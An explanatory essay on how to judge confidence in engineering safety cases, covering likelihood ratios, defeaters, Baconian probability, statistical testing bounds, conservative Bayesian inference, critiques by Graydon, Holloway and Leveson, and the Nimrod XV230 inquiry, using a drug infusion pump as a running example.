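The bottom row shows why the reader's final confidence is a poor measure of the evidence. An engineer who is 94% sure after the weaker test was already 90% sure before it. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends measures that isolate what the evidence contributed. One is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking. It is zero when the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and negative when the evidence counts against the claim. In base 10, the weaker test scores 0.28 and the stronger one 1.28.

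Builders rarely know how often unsafe systems would pass their tests, so Bloomfield and Rushby generally accept rough judgements such as "high" or "low". They think most of the benefit comes from having to imagine the unsafe system. In their manifesto they consider a test oracle, the means of deciding whether each test has passed. The developers argue that the oracle is sound because it worked well on the previous version of the system. But the requirements have changed slightly since then, and an oracle that misjudges the new requirements could have worked equally well on the old version. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that this evidence is worthless without further information.

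The pump's original bench tests had the same weakness. A pump with the restart fault would pass them as often as one without it, so the ratio for that fault was 1, and five thousand more trials would not have raised it. Bloomfield and Rushby advise looking for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, and then for evidence of a different kind, such as a code analysis to follow a series of tests. Two tests that each have a ratio of 1.9 have a combined ratio of about 3.6 if their results are independent. If every unsafe pump that passes the first test would also pass the second, the second test adds no support for the claim.

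### Three kinds of defeater

A reviewer's doubt often starts as a vague unease about some part of the case. Both groups want reviewers to sharpen it into a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. "I'm not happy with the restart tests" gives the team little to work on, but they can check a defeater such as "The restart tests used an old version of the software."

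Goodenough and his colleagues use three kinds of defeater, drawn from work by John Pollock and Henry Prakken on reasoning that new information can overturn. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to think the evidence is wrong. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the claim might not follow even if the evidence is right.

All three can apply to the claim that the pump never delivers more than the entered dose in any sixty minutes. Part of the evidence is the report of the three hundred power-cut trials, and the inference is that a pump that never exceeded the dose in those trials will not exceed it in use.

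Suppose a reviewer suspects that the balance used to weigh the fluid was reading low. This suspicion is an undermining defeater, because if it is true, the report is wrong. The team finds calibration records from before and after the trials showing that the balance was accurate. The defeater is false, but the team keeps it in the case with the answer, so that the next person with the same suspicion can see that someone has checked.

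Another reviewer points out that all the trials used new pumps. The memory chip that stores the count might wear out, so an old pump could give an overdose even if the report is correct. This undercutting defeater is harder to answer. The chip's maker rates it for ten million writes. A pump delivering 6 ml an hour, and recording every tenth of a millilitre, makes sixty writes an hour, or about 526,000 a year if it never stops. At that rate the chip would reach its limit in nineteen years, and the hospital replaces its pumps after ten. A chip might still fail early. The limiter would then probably be unable to read the record and would keep the motor off, but there is a remote chance that the chip would return a believable count that was too low. The team cannot rule this out, so it estimates how likely the failure is and how much harm it could do, judges the risk small enough to accept, and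 records it as a residual doubt.

Then a nurse asks about loose fittings. The engineers hang a bag above a bed, loosen the fitting on the tube and collect 40 ml in ten minutes with the motor switched off. This is a true rebutting defeater, so the claim is false, however many trials the pump has passed. According to Goodenough and colleagues, the team can only change the claim or fix the system. It could claim only that the *motor* never delivers too much, but the hospital wants to know what reaches the patient. It could instead fit a valve that closes whenever the motor is off, and test the pump again.

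Before this experiment, the loose fitting was only a possible gap in the reasoning that an overdose requires the motor. It became a counterexample when the engineers produced an overdose on the bench. Sometimes an investigation instead finds that the counterevidence is mistaken and the reported error is not an error, a possibility that Goodenough (2015) lists in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*.

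Bloomfield and Rushby have helped develop Clarissa, software that keeps track of all this. When a reviewer attaches a defeater to part of a case, the program marks the affected claim, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported until somebody resolves the defeater. A reader can then see how much of the case depends on resolving it. The program doesn't mark the higher claims as false, because a flaw in the argument for a claim doesn't show that the claim is false.

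### Counting the doubts

Goodenough and his colleagues also count doubts. In *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein), they work through the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The evidence is an expert review that found no ambiguities and a set of logs that show no user errors. They list six reasons for doubt:

1. The experts may have reviewed an old design.
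2. The review process may have been deficient.
3. The logs may be inaccurate.
4. There may have been too few user trials.
5. The users may have been untypical.
6. The conditions of use may have been untypical.

In their example, only the first four of the six doubts have been eliminated. They write this as 4|6, read as "four out of six", and call it a Baconian probability. Despite the name, it is neither a fraction nor the chance that the claim is true.

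A score of 9|10 therefore does not mean that a system has a 90% chance of being safe, partly because some doubts matter far more than others. If the pump team has answered nine doubts and the tenth is the loose fitting, the pump is unsafe. If the tenth is the worn memory chip, the chance that the pump is safe may be well above 90%.

The score also depends on how the author divides the argument. In their 2012 report, Goodenough and his colleagues describe a small program with four blocks of code and two routes through them. A single successful test runs three of the blocks and follows one of the routes. From this same test, an author who lists one doubt for each block can report three out of four doubts answered, while an author who lists one for each route can report only one out of two.

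The score can even move in the wrong direction. The pump team could turn 9|10 into 19|20 by raising and answering ten trivial doubts, without making the pump any safer. Bloomfield and Rushby warn about this kind of gaming. A reviewer who found a serious new problem would lower the score to 9|11, although everyone would now know more about the pump.

Goodenough and his colleagues defend the count by comparing it with an ordinary probability. If each block of the small program has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a gross error, the program has a 99.6% chance of being free of such errors before anyone tests it, and 99.9% after the successful test. The test barely changes the probability, but it raises the count from none out of four to three out of four. They think the count better explains why the test should make people more confident. A buyer might reasonably reply that 99.6% was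 the figure they wanted. The most useful part of 9|10 is probably knowing which doubt remains, because a hospital can do more with "we have not ruled out early failure of the memory chip" than with the score. The researchers themselves say they care mainly about the doubts still open.

### Doubts nobody has thought of

The main objection to this view is that nobody can list doubts no one has thought of. If the pump team had not thought of restarts, it could have answered every doubt it knew of and still sold a dangerous pump.

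Goodenough and his colleagues concede that nobody will ever identify all the defeaters, and say that most people find this disturbing at first. They reply that every safety case is open to revision when new information appears, and that somebody always has to decide when to stop looking. Their method lets others examine that decision.

Bloomfield and Rushby compare defeaters to hazards. Engineers judge a hazard analysis by the record of the method and how diligently the team applied it, not by how many hazards it found. A team can search for defeaters systematically too, by asking standard questions about each of the five kinds of step, such as whether the list is complete or whether the test pumps are the same as the pumps on sale.

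Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest asking a separate team to write a countercase, which argues that the system is *unsafe*. That team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. It may raise irrelevant problems, but its different viewpoint may also help it find problems the builders have missed, as the nurse did when correcting the pump engineers' assumptions about the ward.

The comparison with hazard analysis has a weakness, because engineers can judge an established method by its record, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby describe the systematic use of defeaters as new. They say that how best to find and manage defeaters needs further evaluation. If a hospital hears that a team searched hard for defeaters, it can't yet tell how much reassurance to take from that.

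The last part of their reply makes the remaining risks explicit by sorting residual doubts into three levels. A significant doubt poses too much risk on its own, so the team must remove or reduce it. Minor doubts are acceptable one at a time but could add up, so ten might be tolerable and a hundred might not. Negligible doubts pose little risk even together. As an example of minor doubts, a tool that checks code may raise hundreds of alarms that engineers have to assess by hand. One wrongly dismissed alarm might cause a failure only very rarely, but many could cause failures too often.

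This sorting covers only doubts that somebody has already raised. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds a category for doubts about external factors that the developer cannot control, and says that builders can manage doubts about the setting by monitoring the system in use. Monitoring may be the best answer to unforeseen doubts, because experience can reveal problems that no reviewer imagined, but the first sign of a problem with the pump may be a patient's overdose.

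The search for doubts also depends on people wanting to find them. BlackBerry QNX, which used eliminative induction for the 2018 certification of its operating system, thinks the technique makes an assurance case more honest, but says it may not suit a company trying to push an inadequate product through certification. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar point about the Boeing 737 Max, which had fatal crashes caused by design faults in its MCAS flight-control system. They think that Boeing was not following established safety requirements, that the regulator's oversight was weak, and that methods like theirs cannot work without a genuine safety culture.

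To make reviewers more accountable, they recommend that each assessor finish with a written "sentencing statement". In it, the assessor gives a verdict on the system, confirms that they understand it and have actively explored doubts, and says what evidence would prove the verdict wrong. An outsider who can't follow the whole case can at least find out who accepted it and why.

Two reviewers can still disagree about whether a doubt is credible or a risk is small enough, but their disagreement is now about something specific, and an experiment may settle it, as one did for the loose fitting. But no practical experiment will show how often a worn memory chip returns a believable but wrong count. For risks like that, Bloomfield and Rushby currently rely on "best-efforts expert review" to judge the size of the risk and the threshold for accepting it.

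## The view that sufficiency must be measured as a probability

If an expert judges a risk "small enough", the hospital must guess how small it is and how sure the expert is. Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop and their colleagues at City, University of London want numbers for both. The first is a probability of failure, such as an overdose after no more than 1 in 1,000 restarts of the pump. The second is the expert's confidence that this claim is true. Words are risky substitutes because people interpret them differently. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) cites the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where differing interpretations of "fair chance" contributed to the failure.

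The licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s shows what can happen when a safety case doesn't state how much confidence its claims deserve. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how the plant's safety case originally required its software-based protection system to fail no more than 1 in 10,000 of the times it was needed. The experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. Reviewers re-examined the whole plant's safety case and found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. The regulators accepted the new figure, and extensive testing after the licensing supported it.

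But nobody had stated how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident the regulators needed to be. At one stage, people seem to have reasoned that because they were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000, they could treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. Bishop and his colleagues investigated whether anyone could justify this reasoning.

### What a run of passes can support

Suppose the pump gives an overdose after a fraction *p* of its restarts, and that the result of one test does not affect the next. The pump passes a single test with probability 1 − *p*, and passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If this is very small, a pump that bad would be unlikely to get through the tests. Engineers often set the limit at 5%:

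(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the number of passes needed is roughly 3/*p*. For 99% confidence, the 0.05 becomes 0.01 and the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Claim about the failure probability | Passes for 95% confidence | Passes for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
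| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The pump's three hundred power-cut trials are therefore just enough to support a claim of fewer than 1 overdose in 100 restarts. A hospital with fifty pumps, each restarting once a week, has 2,600 restarts a year, so at 1 in 100 it could expect 26 overdoses a year.

The 95% in this calculation describes only the test. A pump with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 would get through 2,995 trials without failing only 5% of the time. The hospital would rather know the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, prefer to calculate that probability, using Bayes' rule. The two approaches require almost the same number of tests if the assessor initially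 treats every failure probability as equally likely.

Either way, the calculation depends on how engineers run the tests. According to Bishop and colleagues, the testers must recognise every failure, and each situation must come up in testing as often as it does in real use. The pump's engineers spread their power cuts across the delivery to test the limiter at awkward moments. This is a sensible way to look for faults, but on a ward the battery may run down slowly rather than cut out cleanly. The figure of 1 in 100 applies to the kind of power cut the engineers tested, and nobody knows how well it carries over to power loss on a ward.

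The calculation also assumes that the pump never fails a test. If it does fail and the engineers fix the fault, they can't carry on counting, because the fix may have introduced a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, engineers can become confident in a fix only by running the software for a long time without seeing a failure that the fix caused.

### Requirements that testing cannot reach

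Civil aviation limits some systems to one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini explain why such a strict limit can make sense. Even if a system meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for thirty years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the limit would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years for a single copy of the system.

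*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, reaches the same conclusion by calculating how long testers would wait for a single failure. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, one copy would run for over 1.1 million years on average before it failed. Ten thousand copies running together would still take 114 years on average to produce a failure, and testers can rarely afford more than ten.

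Testers can sometimes save time by running tests faster than inputs arrive in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure falls to 16 days. This doesn't help with flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second.

Another approach is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement in reliability. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on an experimental program. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after engineers had removed 23 faults, but the last of these would take around 340,000 years to appear. Each further improvement takes longer because the frequent faults tend to appear first, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once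 in roughly 5,000 years of running.

They also calculated what testing alone tells an observer about the future. Let *λ* be the unknown number of failures per hour, so that the system survives *t* hours with probability e^(−*λt*). Suppose the observer starts out knowing nothing and treats every value of *λ* as equally likely. After *T* hours without a failure, high values have become much less believable than low ones, in proportion to e^(−*λT*). Averaging over these updated beliefs gives a simple result:

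Probability of surviving another *t* hours = *T* / (*T* + *t*)

When *t* equals *T*, the probability of survival is one half. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the observer should expect a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours but only an even chance of surviving another thousand. Establishing even odds of surviving a billion hours would take a billion failure-free hours of testing. Someone who wants even odds of surviving a million hours but will test for only a thousand essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before the test begins.

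Such a belief has to come from other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini doubt that enough exists. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all ten projects that used it, and there is no other reason to trust the method, a similar calculation gives a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, that the eleventh project will succeed too. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may not match the world. Good test results and a good development record together justify more confidence than either alone, but not enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that even if engineers built a system that reliable, nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time.

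One way to avoid the problem, they write, is to design the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on software that heavily. The British nuclear industry's guidelines did this by forbidding anyone to assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. If a lower probability was required, there had to be a separate safety mechanism, like the second system at Sizewell B.

### When the claim may be wrong

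Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the pump fails on no more than 1 use in 10,000, and can say nothing about what happens if that is wrong. In the worst case, the remaining 5% belongs to a pump that always fails. The probability that the next use fails is then at most:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0501

The assessor can therefore guarantee only that the probability of failure is at most about 5%, five hundred times worse than the claim. Almost all of that 5% comes from the assessor's doubt about the claim. If the engineers improved the claim to 1 in a billion but the assessor's confidence stayed at 95%, the bound would still be about 5%.

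To treat 1 in 1,000 as the true figure based on a claim of 1 in 10,000, the Sizewell assessor would need about 99.91% confidence in the claim, because the doubt *x* must satisfy (1 − *x*) × 0.0001 + *x* ≤ 0.001. The informal reasoning can be valid, but it requires far more confidence than "reasonably confident" implies.

Few people would expect an aircraft that narrowly missed its safety target to crash on every flight, as the worst case assumes. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) lets the assessor set a less extreme limit on how bad the system could be. In one example, the assessor is 99% confident that the failure probability is no worse than 1 in a billion, and is sure that it is no worse than 1 in 1,000 even if that claim is false. The overall failure probability is then about 1 in 100,000, which is far better than the 1% from the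 worst case but still ten thousand times worse than the claim.

The second limit now determines almost the whole answer, so it needs evidence too. For the pump, the assessor could argue that the power-cut trials would have revealed an overdose after every restart. That rules out a failure probability near 100%, but not one of 1 in 200, because a pump with that failure probability would pass all three hundred trials more than a fifth of the time.

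### Conservative Bayesian inference

An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires the assessor to state, before testing begins, how likely each possible value of the system's failure probability is. Experts find it hard to give even one or two of these figures. Conservative Bayesian inference, which the City group developed, requires only the beliefs the assessor can defend. Many complete sets of beliefs are consistent with these, and the method uses the set that gives the least favourable answer.

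*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves a general version of the problem. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into ranges and says how likely the true value is to fall in each. The calculation then finds the lowest possible probability that the software will handle a certain number of future uses without failing, given its record so far. In the worst case, all the belief in each range falls on a single value, such as exactly 1 in 1,000. No engineer would believe that, but the method doesn't require it, because the result is a lower bound for every assessor whose actual beliefs are consistent with the stated ones.

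The method can show how quickly experience reduces risk. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini take an assessor who is 80% confident that accidents happen on no more than 1 use in 100,000. If nothing is known about the other 20%, the worst-case risk on the first use is about 20%. After 1,000 uses without an accident, it is about 1 in 10,000. A system that failed most of the time would be very unlikely to get through 1,000 uses without an accident, so the worst remaining possibility is a system that fails roughly once in a thousand uses. With more accident-free use, the worst-case risk falls towards 1 in 100,000 but never reaches it. This is a good reason to introduce a new system in small numbers, although the first users bear the risk while the evidence accumulates.

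An estimate is conservative only for a particular question and set of assumptions. Salako and Muhammad point out that the beliefs that give the worst answer to one question about the software may not give the worst answer to another. The usual calculation also assumes that test results are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that without this assumption, worst-case confidence can eventually fall as passes accumulate without limit. This is probably because successes might come in long streaks, which would let a slightly unreliable system keep passing for a very long time. An enormous run of passes may then fit that system better than a reliable one whose results are independent. The pump's engineers therefore need to check that their trials differ from each other, rather than just run more of them.

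### How doubt adds up

All these calculations take the assessor's confidence as an input. In a large assurance case, somebody has to work out that confidence from confidence in many smaller claims.

Suppose the pump is safe only if twenty claims are all true, and the team is 99% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the team multiplies:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

If a team is 99% confident in each of 20 independent claims, it is about 82% confident that all of them are true. If it can't assume independence, its confidence could be as low as 80%, because the 1% doubts add up to 20% when they never overlap. It could also be as high as 99%, if the claims are all true or all false together. To guarantee 99% without assuming anything about how the claims are related, the team would need 99.95% confidence in each.

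Small doubts about individual claims can therefore greatly reduce confidence in a large case. If a case depends on a hundred independent claims, each held with 99% confidence, the confidence that all of them are true is about 37%. Without the assumption of independence, the guaranteed minimum is zero.

Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended both calculations, but no longer do so for general use. The calculated confidence always falls towards the top of the argument, and it depends much more on the number of claims than on how they fit together. They still think multiplication is right when each stage depends on the one before. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Barrett and colleagues, considers a claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer would have to detect a new kind of cyberattack, revise the safety case, and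 then take the system offline. Barrett and colleagues put their confidence in these stages at 48%, 81% and 56%. Each figure assumes that the earlier stages have worked, so the product, about 22%, is the confidence in the whole sequence. Adding up the doubts gives a guaranteed confidence of zero. Multiplying is useful here because a reader could easily assume from the three figures that the plan would work about half the time.

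### Two lines of argument

Doubts accumulate when an argument depends on every claim being true. Adding a second, separate argument for a claim can reduce doubt, because the claim loses its support only if both arguments fail. In 1996 a British defence standard recommended such "two-legged" arguments, though it gave no guidance on how much confidence the second leg adds.

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which testing provides 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning code that should never run. Analysing the program without running it provides 90% confidence. If the weaknesses of the two methods are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, so together they provide 99.5% confidence. However, the assessors may be only 90% confident that the methods are independent and different enough. Multiplying by this figure reduces the combined confidence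 to 89.5%.

This last figure is too pessimistic, since testing alone provided 95% and adding a second argument shouldn't weaken the first. Bloomfield and Rushby's own bound for overlapping arguments is never lower than the confidence from the stronger argument alone. The reduction is still a useful warning that nearly all the benefit of a second argument depends on its being independent of the first.

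A shared assumption can remove most of the benefit of combining two lines of evidence, or legs. Suppose engineers test a drug pump and another team analyses its software, and each leg provides 95% confidence that the pump is safe. Both teams compare the pump with the same written specification, and there is a 4% chance that the specification is wrong in a way that would let patients receive an overdose. Only about 1% of the 5% doubt in each leg isn't shared. With both legs, the remaining doubt is therefore about 4.01%, which is the 4% from the specification plus about 0.01% for the chance that both methods fail separately. If the two legs had been independent, it would have been 0.25%. The second leg took a lot of work and reduced the doubt by only about one percentage point, so the team would have done better to check the specification.

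Experience with software suggests that such overlaps are common. Engineers have had several teams write the same program separately, hoping that the versions would fail on different inputs. Littlewood and Strigini report that this improves reliability, but much less than it would if the versions failed independently. The teams make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely than average to make another fail. Two groups reviewing the same pump may well find the same things difficult.

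### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Other researchers have proposed more elaborate ways to calculate confidence in a whole argument. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve such techniques from fifteen papers. Five used networks of linked probabilities, six used theories of evidence that treat disbelief and uncertainty as separate quantities, and one used weighted averages. They tried to reproduce each technique's published example, then changed it slightly to see whether the answer still made sense. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third had an example unsuitable for this test.

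In one example, a system had 21 hazards. With good evidence on all of them, the technique gave 80% support for the claim that the engineers had dealt with every hazard. Graydon and Holloway then replaced the evidence on one hazard with evidence that pointed strongly the other way. Support fell only to 76.5%, and the technique still rated the argument acceptable. They found that six of the techniques could mask unfavourable evidence in this way. In practice, engineers should investigate a result like that before calculating an average.

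Combining nineteen of the hazards into one reduced support from 76.5% to 8%, even though the system and the evidence were the same. Three techniques were this sensitive to how the author happened to divide up the hazards.

In another technique, a crucial assumption hardly affected the result. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%. Yet someone who believes the list is almost certainly incomplete has little reason to think the system is safe. One question in a third technique was whether there was information about the competence of the people who wrote the hazard list, and a record showing that they were incompetent counted as a yes.

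The counterexamples show that these techniques can go wrong, but not how often. A technique could fail on unusual cases and still be better than unaided judgement. Graydon and Holloway accept this, but reply that the technique's supporters have to demonstrate that it is better, and that the published evidence was thin. They found one experiment, with 31 master's students, and one survey of 21 safety experts. They also worry that a precise figure can make people trust a poor assessment more than they would if it were expressed in words. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the Challenger space shuttle, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

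This criticism does not apply to everything in the City group's work. The failure-free testing formula and the 5% bound both follow directly from their assumptions. But the bound requires someone to supply a level of confidence, and if that level comes from one of the techniques Graydon and Holloway examined, the bound is no more reliable than the technique.

### Logic first, numbers afterwards

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these problems come from relying on one calculation for too much. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound and resolve the defeaters, and they assign numbers only to cases that pass. The case with the bad evidence on one hazard would not reach that stage, because a reviewer would already have rejected the claim about that hazard. The case with 0.1% confidence in its list of hazards would not reach it either.

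This is a good answer to the extreme examples, but a claim can be weak without being obviously false. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the numbers can help reviewers notice such claims. Yet for separate hazards they recommend an average weighted by importance, which can hide a weak claim. Suppose the team is 95% confident that the pump controls one hazard and 50% confident that it controls another, equally important one. The average is 72.5%, but if the top claim is that the pump controls *both* hazards, it can't be more probable than 50%. The average is a better measure of how much of the total concern the team has dealt with.

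Bloomfield and Rushby's reply about dividing up hazards is also incomplete. If an author splits the first hazard into ten and gives all eleven equal weight, the average rises from 72.5% to 90.9%. They call this example contrived and say that confidence in each smaller claim would naturally change. But it may not change if each part already has its own evidence. A better answer, which their own formula allows, is that an author who splits a hazard should also split its weight. Each of the ten parts then gets a tenth of the first hazard's original half of the weight, and the average stays at 72.5%.

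They do not intend the figures to replace the decision. Slides on their software, *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, limit the numbers to finding weak parts of an argument, comparing arguments and assessing residual risks. This makes errors less dangerous, but the hospital still needs to know what risk its patients face. For that, Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula of the same form as the City group's bound:

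Overall risk = confidence in the case × risk if the case is right + doubt about the case × risk if it is wrong

Both groups therefore need to know how often a case that looks sound turns out to be wrong, and how bad the system is when that happens. No calculation within a single case can provide this. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) calls the expensive analyses behind such claims "so often wrong". Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study past claims to find out how often they failed and by how much. If 1 claim in 50 had failed in some industry, an assessor there would need a specific reason to state more than 98% confidence in the next one.

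## The view that builders should follow rules and search for hazards instead

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aerospace engineering at MIT, criticizes safety cases because she thinks a team asked to show that its system is safe will look for reasons to believe it is, when it should look for ways the system can hurt people. She advised the presidential commission on the oil spill that began after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010. The commission recommended safety cases, and she singled out that recommendation as one she had reservations about in her testimony, the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*.

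Suppose a manager asks the infusion pump's engineers to show that it never gives an overdose. They collect bench tests, certificates from suppliers and a year of trouble-free use on a trial ward. All of this is relevant, but it all supports the claim because the engineers were looking for support. A technician has also noted that the limiter's count once read zero after a battery change. Someone looking for faults would investigate that note, but it has no obvious place in the case the engineers are assembling, so even honest engineers might leave it out. Leveson says that people seldom look for evidence against the goal they are pursuing, and often ignore it when they come across it.

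The same aim of persuading a regulator encourages teams to write the case late, after the design and testing are finished, when adding a paragraph of argument takes much less work than a redesign. Kelly calls the result an "apologetic safety case", in which the team admits that something doesn't quite work and then explains why that is acceptable. Leveson describes organisations with a "paperwork culture", where employees write elaborate arguments that the system is safe and spend little time making it safe.

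Some supporters of safety cases accept part of this criticism. Habli and colleagues reject the premise that teams only produce cases at the end of development, but they find the risk of confirmation bias credible. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that a case free of the bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. One remedy is to search for defeaters, but Leveson would rather have engineers search for hazards.

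### Starting from the harm

Leveson wants engineers to start with the harm that must not happen and work out what could cause it while they can still change the design. Older methods of hazard analysis assume that accidents happen because components fail. Leveson and Thomas (2023), in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, argue that this assumption was reasonable for electromechanical machines, but that when software is involved, the most common kind of accident is one where every part meets its specification and the specification is wrong.

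Their own technique, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), therefore treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each process and lists the commands each controller can give. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. Finally, the analyst asks what could lead the controller to make that mistake. According to Leveson, a frequent cause is that the controller's model of the process no longer matches the process.

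The pump's restart fault fits this pattern well. The limiter's command cuts power to the motor, and withholding that command is dangerous once the patient has received the full dose. The limiter would withhold it if a power loss had erased its count, because the count would then be too low. Nothing in the limiter has broken, so an analyst who asked only which parts might fail could easily miss the problem. The analyst still has to think of power losses, but the method at least requires considering how the count could be wrong.

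As evidence that this kind of engineering works, Leveson cites SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that does not use safety cases. By her count, the navy lost a submarine every two to three years on average until it set up the programme after the *Thresher* sank in 1963. It has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. (The *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968, had not been certified.) Peter Wilkinson, who regulated offshore oil for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) from 1991 to 2001, doubts that the comparison applies to his industry. He argues in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that one organisation runs a few similar classes of submarine, whereas many companies run oil platforms that are nearly all different.

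### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in the lower fuselage, where the crew couldn't reach the fire and there was no automatic system to put it out. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

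In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave traced the danger to poor design and modifications from the 1960s onwards, which meant that fuel could touch pipes at 400 degrees at any time. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s alarmed no one because people had come to see them as normal. By the early 2000s the RAF was flying the ageing aircraft harder and repeatedly postponing its retirement, while the Ministry of Defence was distracted by reorganisation and budget cuts.

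The safety case was the best opportunity to catch the problem. Military safety cases were fairly new, since the regime dated only from 2002, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew up the Nimrod case with a project team at the ministry, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave says BAE Systems took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base, RAF Kinloss, took part, and very few of them knew the case existed. The sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

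Forty percent of the risks had not been closed off or properly mitigated, including the one that destroyed XV230. The case also did not address the lack of fire suppression in a part of the aircraft where fuel and very hot pipes lay close together. *The Nimrod Review* calls the document "a lamentable job from start to finish" and describes its production as a story of incompetence, complacency and cynicism.

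Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long documents in obscure language, partly to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and described old aircraft as they were designed, ignoring decades of wear. They also argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining why it might not be, which is the criticism closest to Leveson's. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process, but not whether the content was right. Many of these complaints had already come up at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to "chase paper trails".

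Leveson cites Nimrod as an accident that safety cases contributed to. This is well supported, since Haddon-Cave says that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" by giving people false security. But the fatal risk was among those left open, so the failure was more in following it up than in finding it. The aircraft had also flown with the danger for decades before anyone wrote the safety case, and earlier approval methods had not removed the danger.

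Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but reform them. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* quotes him as saying that XV230 would not have been lost if its case had been prepared "with proper skill, care and attention". He recommended that the services and their regulator write the cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each aircraft would have one case, kept up to date throughout its life. The cases should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

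He also wanted to rename them "risk cases". The existing defence standard required a compelling case that a system is safe, and he proposed replacing this with "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable). John McDermid and Tim Kelly of York had similarly advised him that whoever writes a case should argue that the risks are controlled and show where more work is necessary. This change answers part of Leveson's objection because it gives the writer a reason to list what is wrong with the aircraft. Writing the case in-house involves people who know the aircraft, though they may also be under pressure to keep it flying.

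According to a statement by Haddon-Cave, the Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations in December 2009, including a new approach to safety cases. The ministry kept using safety cases, and its *JSP 815 Element 4 Risk assessments and safety cases* (2024) sets out what defence organisations must do about them.

### What aviation rules ask of builders

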